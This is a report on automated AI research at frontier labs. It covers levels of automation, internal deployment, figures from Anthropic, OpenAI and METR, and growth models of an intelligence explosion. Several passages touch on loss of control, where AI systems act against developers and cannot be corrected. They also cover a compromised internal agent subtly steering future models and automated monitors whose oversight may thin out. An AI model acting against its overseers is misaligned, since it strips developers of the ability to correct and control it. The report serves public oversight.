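# Fully automated AI research inside a company: the case for public oversight and the cost of late disclosure

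## What automated AI research inside a company is

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to propose ideas, write code, run experiments and judge the results in order to develop better AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already do some of this. AI research is fully automated when it no longer needs human researchers, even if people still set limits or approve spending. No company has disclosed reaching this stage. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, trace the idea to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Their report came out of a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from AI companies,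 government, academia and civil society.

Suppose a frontier developer trains a model and, instead of selling access to it, runs tens of thousands of copies in its own data centres as research agents. These are programs that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor and a cluster of chips. Some agents read the results of recent experiments and choose the next ones. Others write the code, launch the runs, restart them when they crash and write up the results. The best findings go into the training run for the next model, which then replaces the current one in all of these jobs. Customers keep using an older model and see no change. The people who know how the new model was made are a few executives, the staff who maintain the chips, and some researchers who now mostly read summaries.

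Nobody has shown that such a company exists, but some of its features are on developers' own roadmaps. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicted in February 2026 that the effective workforce of each leading lab would grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it software. The essay also warned that this would happen out of public view, with no single event that an observer could recognise as the start. If full automation arrives gradually, outsiders who ask about it will need a definition that someone can apply to the work piece by piece.

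### The research cycle and the levels of automation

AI research runs in a cycle of roughly seven steps. Someone has an idea, for instance that a different mix of training data will make a model better at mathematics, and turns it into code. They then run an experiment, usually on a small model because small models take less compute to train, and interpret the result, which may be a real gain, a fluke or a bug. Ideas that seem to work go into a full-scale training run, which can occupy a large share of the company's chips for weeks or months. The company then evaluates what the new model can do and how safely it behaves, and decides what to try next.

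Toner and colleagues divide this work between two kinds of employee. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, make sense of unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve the computing power. The engineers' work has proved easier to hand over to AI. OpenAI's research team used its Codex model to monitor and debug the training run for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to a company statement quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. In evaluation, researchers now routinely have one language model grade the outputs of another. The scientists' work has been handed over less evenly. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some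 projects, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Three levels of automation are worth keeping apart. Under assistance, a person does the task and hands pieces of it to an AI system. Under AI-led work, the AI system carries most of a task from start to finish and a person supervises. Under full automation, AI systems drive the whole process. No developer has published definitions that go step by step, but when one applies the three levels to the cycle, the human's part comes out roughly like this:

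| Step | Assistance | AI-led, with human supervision | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Thinks of the hypothesis, perhaps with AI suggestions | Poses the problem, accepts or rejects AI proposals | At most rules some topics out |
| Code | Writes and reviews it while AI fills in parts | Reads a sample, or the parts that look risky | Nothing |
| Experiment | Designs it and launches it | Sets a budget of chips and time for the task | Sets an overall budget |
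| Interpretation | Works out what the results mean | Checks the AI system's write-up | May read summaries |
| Training run | Chooses the recipe and watches the run | Approves the recipe, can stop the run | Approves the spending, can stop the run |
| Evaluation | Writes the tests and judges the answers | Chooses the tests, spot-checks AI grading | Sets limits that a new model must meet |
| What to do next | Sets the direction | Sets the direction, with AI recommendations to hand | Nothing, within the limits |

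A company can fall in different columns for different parts of its work. Public evidence suggests that the leading developers are roughly at the right-hand side for coding but still firmly on the left for research direction. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that several labs report AI writing most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

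The middle column is easy to misread. When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, it meant that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision, as the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* explains. In a project that illustrates this, Anthropic gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week. The agents came close to solving it in 800 hours of combined running time, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. But people had chosen the problem, which is a large part of research.

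One rough way to tell the levels apart is to imagine that every researcher goes on holiday for a month. Under assistance, the work stops on the first day. Under AI-led work, it continues until the agents run out of assigned tasks or need a person to judge whether a result is good. Under full automation, the research continues as usual. The test is useful because people can keep signing off on work long after their approval has stopped mattering. A researcher who approves two hundred experiments a day without reading any of them closely appears in the records as a supervisor, but the research no longer needs that person. AISI raised a version of this worry in a letter to the British prime minister in November 2026. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, if AI systems produce more code and more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI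 systems.

A company that fully automated its research would still employ people, because it would also need to raise money, buy and house chips, hire, and negotiate with suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of acquiring scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised, a job that may stay with people for some time. A large staff therefore would not show that humans are doing the research.

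### Internal deployment

A company can automate its AI research before it releases anything. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the system ever reaches customers. It can begin with a message to staff, while a public release has a date and usually comes with some account of the developer's tests. Within hours of a public release, many outsiders are also trying to make the model misbehave.

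Researchers at frontier developers often work with new models before the public can, Toner and colleagues report. According to AISI's letter, the lead is several months for the strongest models, and companies may never release some of them. Research agents inside a lab also have wider permissions than a customer's chatbot, which works with whatever the customer gives it. Sarma and colleagues say these agents have insider-level access to the company's most sensitive code, data and models. Their work also has a different purpose, because its output goes into the next model. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises during training, which was far more than he could have built by hand. A flaw in those environments would pass into any model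 trained on them.

Internal systems may also have lighter safeguards than public ones, though there is less evidence for this than for the other differences. Developers add many of a public model's safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests and monitoring accounts, to stop strangers from misusing it. Staff who measure a model's hacking ability need a version that does not refuse. Companies probably differ in whether agents doing everyday research tasks also run without these protections. An internal system could even be monitored more closely than a public one because of what it can reach.

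The distinction matters for oversight because much outside scrutiny is tied to a model's release. If testers, journalists and customers first see a model on its launch day, the company may already have used it for months to help build its successor.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about automated AI research tend to combine three claims: AI systems do the research, AI progress speeds up as a result, and people lose control of the systems this research produces. A person can accept the first claim, or the first two, and still doubt the next.

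Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones again. Some companies apply the term to any AI contribution to the next model, others only to a fully autonomous process, and AISI's primer uses it for full automation itself. The loosest meaning describes an existing practice. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Automating research does not necessarily create this loop, because a company could automate all of its research into running existing models more cheaply, pass the savings to customers and never produce a better AI researcher.

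An intelligence explosion is a large and rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by the loop. A 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, defines it as a sharp speed-up that fits years of advances into months or less, according to MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026). The loop can run without causing one. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes an experiment in which a system named A-Evolve-Training spent four rounds trying out training techniques on a language model, using the results of each round to change its approach in the next. The language model improved modestly. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating ever better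 AI by itself is "nonsense", partly because a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. His objection is mostly about how far the loop can go, and it gives much less reason to doubt that a company could hand the software side of its research to AI.

Automating AI research does not guarantee faster progress. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research but each further improvement becomes so hard to find that capabilities level off. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. By Hyperdimensional's count, the gap between new models shrank from between six and nine months to three or four after developers learned to train models that reason at length before answering. That speedup came from a discovery, not from AI taking over the research. An outsider who watches only the pace of releases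 could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much of the research is automated.

Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them, is also a separate matter. A company might make two years of ordinary progress in one year and still examine every model properly before using it. Competition makes that restraint hard to keep up, and participants at the Georgetown workshop expected human oversight to decline as automation grew, but companies could still choose it. Control could also fail without any speed-up. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone who compromised an internal research agent could subtly influence future AI systems.

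The evidence that AI research is moving towards full automation is stronger than the evidence about the consequences. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, judge that rapid movement towards full automation has empirical support, but that it is less clear how much it will accelerate capabilities or pose severe risks. AISI's letter finds no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. The letter also describes whether capabilities will outrun control as highly uncertain. The lack of evidence that safety techniques will be adequate is a good reason to inspect them, but it does not show that they will fail.

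### Who is outside, and what each needs to know

"Outsiders" includes at least governments, the public and independent experts, who each use the same facts differently. In December 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out the British prime minister's proposed principles for an international agreement. Two of those principles involve the same groups: developers should tell governments and the public about the risks, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage them.

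Governments need warning early enough to act on it. Faster research could bring forward capabilities that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and AISI's primer notes that it could outpace the work of measuring capabilities and testing protections. A government therefore wants to know how much of the research AI leads, what the newest internal model can do and what the company plans to train next. It can receive much of this in confidence. The US and UK governments can also have quite different access at the same time. AISI gets access before release through voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 it disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

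Independent evaluators check whether what a company says about itself is true. One example is the non-profit METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Evaluators need access to the internal model, records of what the agents did, and staff who will answer questions. This access matters more to them than announcements, because a percentage in a press release is of little use if they cannot see how the company calculated it.

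The public needs less technical detail and has a different reason to be told. OpenAI has written that whether and how to proceed with recursive self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", and voters cannot make an informed choice about a programme they have never heard of. They can use a plain account of how far automation has gone, whether it is speeding up and what has gone wrong. But whatever a company publishes also reaches its competitors, foreign governments and criminals, so details of a training method, or of an unpatched weakness in a research agent, perhaps should go only to a government or an evaluator.

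A company can be open with one group but not another. A ministry might learn of an event inside the company within a day, while newspaper readers learn of it a year later. The disclosure delay is the time between such an event and the moment an outside party learns of it, so any figure for the delay means little unless we know which party it refers to.

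## How much of the research AI does now, and who has measured it

Most public figures on how much AI research AI systems do come from Anthropic and OpenAI. They are hard to compare because the companies variously measure lines of code, tasks, hours of agent work, or the pace at which new models improve. Anthropic's figure for code is the highest. Business Standard reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's figure for fully autonomous research is zero. Most of the argument about how far automation has gone concerns the work that falls between writing code and doing research autonomously.

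### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index on 17 September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The scale starts at AL0, where AI plays no part. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it does most of the task under human supervision. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it would identify a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement. By August, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

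To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using its own models to gather and grade evidence about Claude's work, and the lack of a standard method. Work records probably capture what an agent did better than what a researcher worked out beforehand, which would give the agent too much credit. But a cautious grader might assign too low a level whenever a person appears in the thread.

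The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may overstate how much Claude's abilities changed, because a task counts towards the 26% only once it reaches AL4. The published shares imply that nearly two thirds of the work is at AL3, one level below. If many of those tasks are close to AL4, a modest gain in reliability could move enough of them up to bring the index above 50%.

"Supervises" is also a loose word, since AL4 can describe a researcher who checks every result or one who reads a summary at the end of the day. The 26% figure does not distinguish between them. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked all of their actions and blocked roughly one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person, though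 researchers also look at the output of the agents they have set to work.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has published success rates and hours of agent work instead of a single index. On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still choose the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

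An AI system can meet that definition without being reliable, because the definition covers only what the system "can" do. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that the agents needed someone to step in more than half the time on tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intern who sometimes finishes a three-day job but usually needs help with a one-day job is useful, but nobody would leave that intern in charge of the project.

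According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour by mid-August, up from less than one in June. An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous running, however much the agent gets done. An agent can do a human day's work in twenty minutes or run for eight hours without making progress. OpenAI also sorted the agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Agent use grew in every phase from January to August, but writing code remained by far the largest use and high-level planning stayed rare.

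Traffic has declined on the internal channel where OpenAI's researchers ask colleagues for help with technical faults, and one team has reportedly closed its staffed support sessions. The researchers have presumably found help elsewhere. This is one of the less prominent findings but among the more persuasive, because it does not depend on anyone's estimate of their own productivity.

On 18 November OpenAI published an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. From March to October, the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. They succeeded 29% of the time at building the environments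 in which models are trained and tested, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

A 25% success rate at a coding task is compatible with reports that AI writes most of the code at leading labs. If AI writes nearly every line of a program but a person steps in three times to correct its course, the program counts as almost entirely AI-written, and the task counts as one the agent failed to complete alone.

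OpenAI warned that the rising success rates may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The rate can rise without any improvement in the model if staff learn what agents are good at and delegate more of those tasks, but it understates improvement if staff respond to better agents by handing over harder work. Both probably happened, and the published numbers are not enough to separate the two effects.

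By October each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. August's figure of 3.1 is not comparable with October's because its denominator is hours of human labour. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000.

The update also contains some evidence about who comes up with ideas, which counts of tasks and hours tend to miss. OpenAI asked researchers where the core ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the staff who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the update, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya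 completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are a few people's recollections of who thought of what, which would be weak evidence even if only humans were involved. Still, they are roughly what one would expect to see at first if AI were starting to do more in research than carry out instructions.

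### Tests on open-ended and long tasks

In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents could do a whole research project. They describe the study in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave each question to an agent with six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of credit for model use. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' work.

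They rejected both papers. The agents had handled the engineering, but their judgement was poor throughout, according to the team, which spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after quick tests on low-quality or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day. An automated reviewer raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents stopped with hours left and less than half of the credit spent.

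Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The lead researchers acknowledge that they are sceptical of explosive AI progress, and they recruited co-authors who disagree with them. The test also covered the software around the model, which manages time, notes and reviews, so better software might fix some of the failures without a better model. Companies now have newer models than the ones available in July. Even so, the agents could do work that is easy to check but did badly at deciding whether to spend another day on an idea, which fits OpenAI's finding that agents rarely do high-level planning.

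METR measures something narrower, the length of task that an AI system can complete in 50% of attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To set an upper bound, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours.

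Such tasks are also tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do inside companies. He compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's tasks, and finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI also reports that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of longer ones, so the task length they complete half the time is probably two or three hours, far below METR's 16.

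Naam's claim about the gap is well supported. A benchmark with automatic scoring leaves out colleagues, unclear goals and half-broken internal tools, and agents evidently do worse when they have to deal with these. His claim about slow growth is weaker because it covers only four months and, like OpenAI's own figures, is affected by changes in what researchers delegate. If researchers gave the agents harder work over the summer, the measured length would grow slowly even if the agents improved quickly.

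### Why a high share can mean a small speed-up

None of the figures so far measures how much faster AI research is going. That requires the speed multiplier, which is how many times faster AI progress is than at its earlier, ordinary rate.

Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks and takes 100 hours. Eight are coding tasks that take five hours each, or 40 hours in all. The other two, choosing what to test and working out what the results mean, take 30 hours each. If agents take over all eight coding tasks and finish each in half an hour, AI writes 100% of the code and leads 80% of the tasks, but the project still takes 64 hours, so it runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the agents coded instantly, the project would take 60 hours, so the speedup could not exceed 1.7 times.

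Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a process that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world* reports an example at Anthropic, where human review of code became the constraint once Claude was writing most of it.

The example leaves out some things that could raise the multiplier. Agents may let a lab run several projects at once, which helps if it has enough chips to run them and enough people to judge the results. AI can also contribute a lot while doing little of the work. If Codex did supply an insight that made a pretraining method succeed, that insight may have been more valuable than months of routine coding, yet it would add almost nothing to a count of the tasks AI completed.

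The volume of code is a particularly poor guide to how much AI contributes to research. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in 2026 as in 2024, and in a survey of 130 employees the typical respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks these figures probably overstate the gain. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it, including code that would not have been worth an engineer's time before. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion on the forum LessWrong, argues that eight times the code implies a much smaller speed-up in research, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

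METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that its models posed very little danger of automating research. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, based on other evidence.

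### How much faster progress is going

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provides the most direct evidence on speed. METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, and interviewed about 15 staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

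The main published support for the estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the company's models had climbed this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed how uncertain that share was. Staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

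The pace of progress can therefore double without AI having caused the whole increase. If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's recent estimates were lower than METR's. They were at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document that accompanies a model, and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. The intervals are too wide to settle whether AI alone has doubled the pace. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

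The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from models that the public had not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that over about six months Anthropic had built several unreleased models, with training runs that finished between July and October. METR calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could plausibly argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. Informed outsiders had expected much less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a multiplier of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

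METR's estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, so it may exaggerate the gain in general ability. METR also notes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR called this very weak evidence and did not rely on staff impressions. If the company's research is going only twice as fast, the poll figure is probably far too high, and most of the individual gain probably doesn't carry over to the company's research as a whole.

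OpenAI's progress appears to have accelerated less than Anthropic's. On the company's internal version of the Epoch index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the frontier since late 2024. Agent work per researcher, meanwhile, rose elevenfold between May and October alone. The contrast with Anthropic is partly due to the baselines, because Epoch's 14 points already come from a fast period, while METR compared Anthropic with an earlier and slower one. Progress also lags behind agent work, since what agents did in September would mostly show up in models that OpenAI had not finished by November. Still, the elevenfold rise in agent hours has not so far produced anything close to an elevenfold rise in progress, and OpenAI had cautioned in September that the overall pace would probably not keep up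 with such measures of agent work.

### Who produced the numbers

Kirgis and colleagues did not need any company's internal records, but without them they could study only how agents perform outside a lab. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, its June account of its own automation, that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on the share of research that AI does, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas.

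METR's assessment is the main exception to self-reporting, but only a partial one. Anthropic invited METR in, supplied the data and had the right to redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers cannot check the reasoning behind its main estimate. METR accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to models and free usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

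ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as the right trade-off. METR used its access to compare the risk report that Anthropic had published in August with a private version and other internal data, which outsiders could not have done by themselves. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Nearly every other data series on automation inside a lab, including the 26%, the 46% and the 5.7 agent-workdays, comes from the company it describes.

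## How automation could speed up AI progress, and what could limit it

If AI tools made a company's researchers twice as productive and then stopped improving, its research would run at double speed from then on. If that research kept improving the tools, it could keep getting faster. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is compatible with either case. Economists have a standard equation for telling the two apart, and several groups have tried to estimate its parameters.

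### A growth model of the feedback loop

Let A be the level of a company's AI software, meaning how much useful work its models can do on a fixed set of chips. A doubles if the models come to cost half as much to run, or if they become capable enough to be worth twice as many of the old ones. Let R be research effort, the amount of work that people or AI agents put into raising A. The model is then:

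growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the rate of progress. Economists usually put it at 1 or lower, because researchers working in parallel repeat some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, a company can remove the duplicated text from its training data only once, and then needs a new idea (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

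While people do the research, a rise in A doesn't increase R, so a company has to keep adding researchers and chips to keep A growing at a steady rate. Once AI does the research, R grows along with A, because making the software twice as good is like doubling the research staff. The growth rate then becomes A^(λ − β). As A rises, this rate increases if λ is larger than β and decreases if λ is smaller.

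Suppose β is 1. With λ at 1.2, every doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15%, so each doubling takes about 0.87 of the time of the last. With λ at 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last. The difference looks small at first. If the first doubling takes three months, the sequence runs as follows:

| Time taken, in months | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
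| First doubling | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second doubling | 2.6 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Fifth doubling | 1.7 | 3 | 6.9 |
| Tenth doubling | 0.9 | 3 | 19.5 |
| All ten | 17 | 30 | 91 |

Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take less than a year and a half in the accelerating case and more than seven years in the slowing case. If the exponents in the accelerating case stayed constant, A would reach infinity after 23 months, so they must change at some point. There is a limit to what software can do on fixed hardware, and nobody knows how far above the level of human researchers it lies.

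Even if duplicated work keeps the exponent at 1 or below, λ can be 1.2 when a doubling of A more than doubles research effort, for instance because agents become better at choosing experiments as well as cheaper to run. Growth can also accelerate with a λ below 1 if β is lower still. The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses the same ratio of 0.7 but finds that each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% here, because it assumes no duplicated work and a higher β.

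Even in the slowing case, progress could start with a burst of speed, because full automation would probably bring a sudden jump in research effort before any feedback loop had time to operate. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the September 2026 paper whose authors include Hinton, Bengio and Clark, says that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. If effort rose only tenfold and λ stayed at 0.7, progress would immediately run about five times as fast. If software had been doubling every six months, it would go through nearly eight doublings in about two years, instead of almost four years, before the pace fell back to its earlier level. Anyone watching the programme for the first year could therefore see very fast progress even though it was slowing down.

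### Computing power for experiments

The simple model leaves out the chips that agents need to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Adding this limit makes research effort depend on both agents and experiments. If the two count equally and the number of experiments stays fixed, doubling the agents raises effort by only about 40%. This halves the effective λ, so the accelerating case, with λ at 1.2, becomes a slowing one at 0.6, and each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. If agents are useless without a matching number of experiments, extra agents add nothing, and with β at 1 each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

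The main argument against a fixed computing limit is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a company learns to train a given model with half the computing power, it can run twice as many experiments of that size on the same chips, so the limit rises as the software improves. Eth and Davidson add that AI agents could find bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and learn more from small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

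This works only if small experiments remain informative. A technique that works on a small model may fail on a very large one, and testing it at full size takes a large share of the company's chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate was that researchers and computing power substitute for each other easily, which would allow the loop to continue. When they accounted for experiments having to grow with frontier models, they found almost no substitution. Both estimates rest on limited data, so for now the choice between them depends mostly on whether one believes experiments must grow in this way.

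A fixed supply of computing power could also limit software progress, because some past software improvements helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useful only up to the scale of the available computing power, so capabilities stop improving if the number of chips stops growing. They also point out that developers may have found so many large-scale improvements because they were scaling up and looking for them. If so, a lab with fixed hardware might find other kinds of improvements.

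### Training time

An agent's discovery improves the other agents only once it reaches the model they run on. Some discoveries can be used at once, such as better instructions or a more efficient way of running the same model. Others have to wait for a training run that lasts months. With that delay, research effort today in the mathematical model depends on the level of A when the last training run began.

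A fixed delay between generations of agents keeps A from reaching infinity in a finite time. Growth could still accelerate, because each generation could make more progress than the last during the same wait. A company could also use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each takes nine tenths as long, they would fit into 20 months.

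Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They cite Davidson's estimate that it would make the period between full automation and strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long. The weak point in this argument is that efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to train better models, which weakens the loop. Eth and Davidson accept that a company might not be able to shorten its runs and keep the loop accelerating at the same time.

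### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI can do 95% of research tasks, but progress still requires the other 5%. The company can move all its human researchers onto those remaining tasks, which then get 20 times as much attention as before. Once the company reaches this 20-fold limit, more or better agents add nothing to R, and growth slows as ideas get harder to find. The loop can continue only if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking, to 2%, then 1% and so on.

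Tadepalli turns this into a second condition for acceleration. Software progress must also automate the remaining human tasks quickly enough, besides making each chip do more research. Both are needed because agents that use less compute are eventually limited by the work that only people can do, and wider abilities alone spread a fixed number of chips over more tasks.

In his model, an explosion can happen even though AI never automates quite everything. Whether it does depends on how fast the human share of the work falls. Anyone who plans to wait for full automation before becoming concerned could therefore be too late, because the acceleration could begin while people were still doing some of the work.

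### Judgement that lags behind coding

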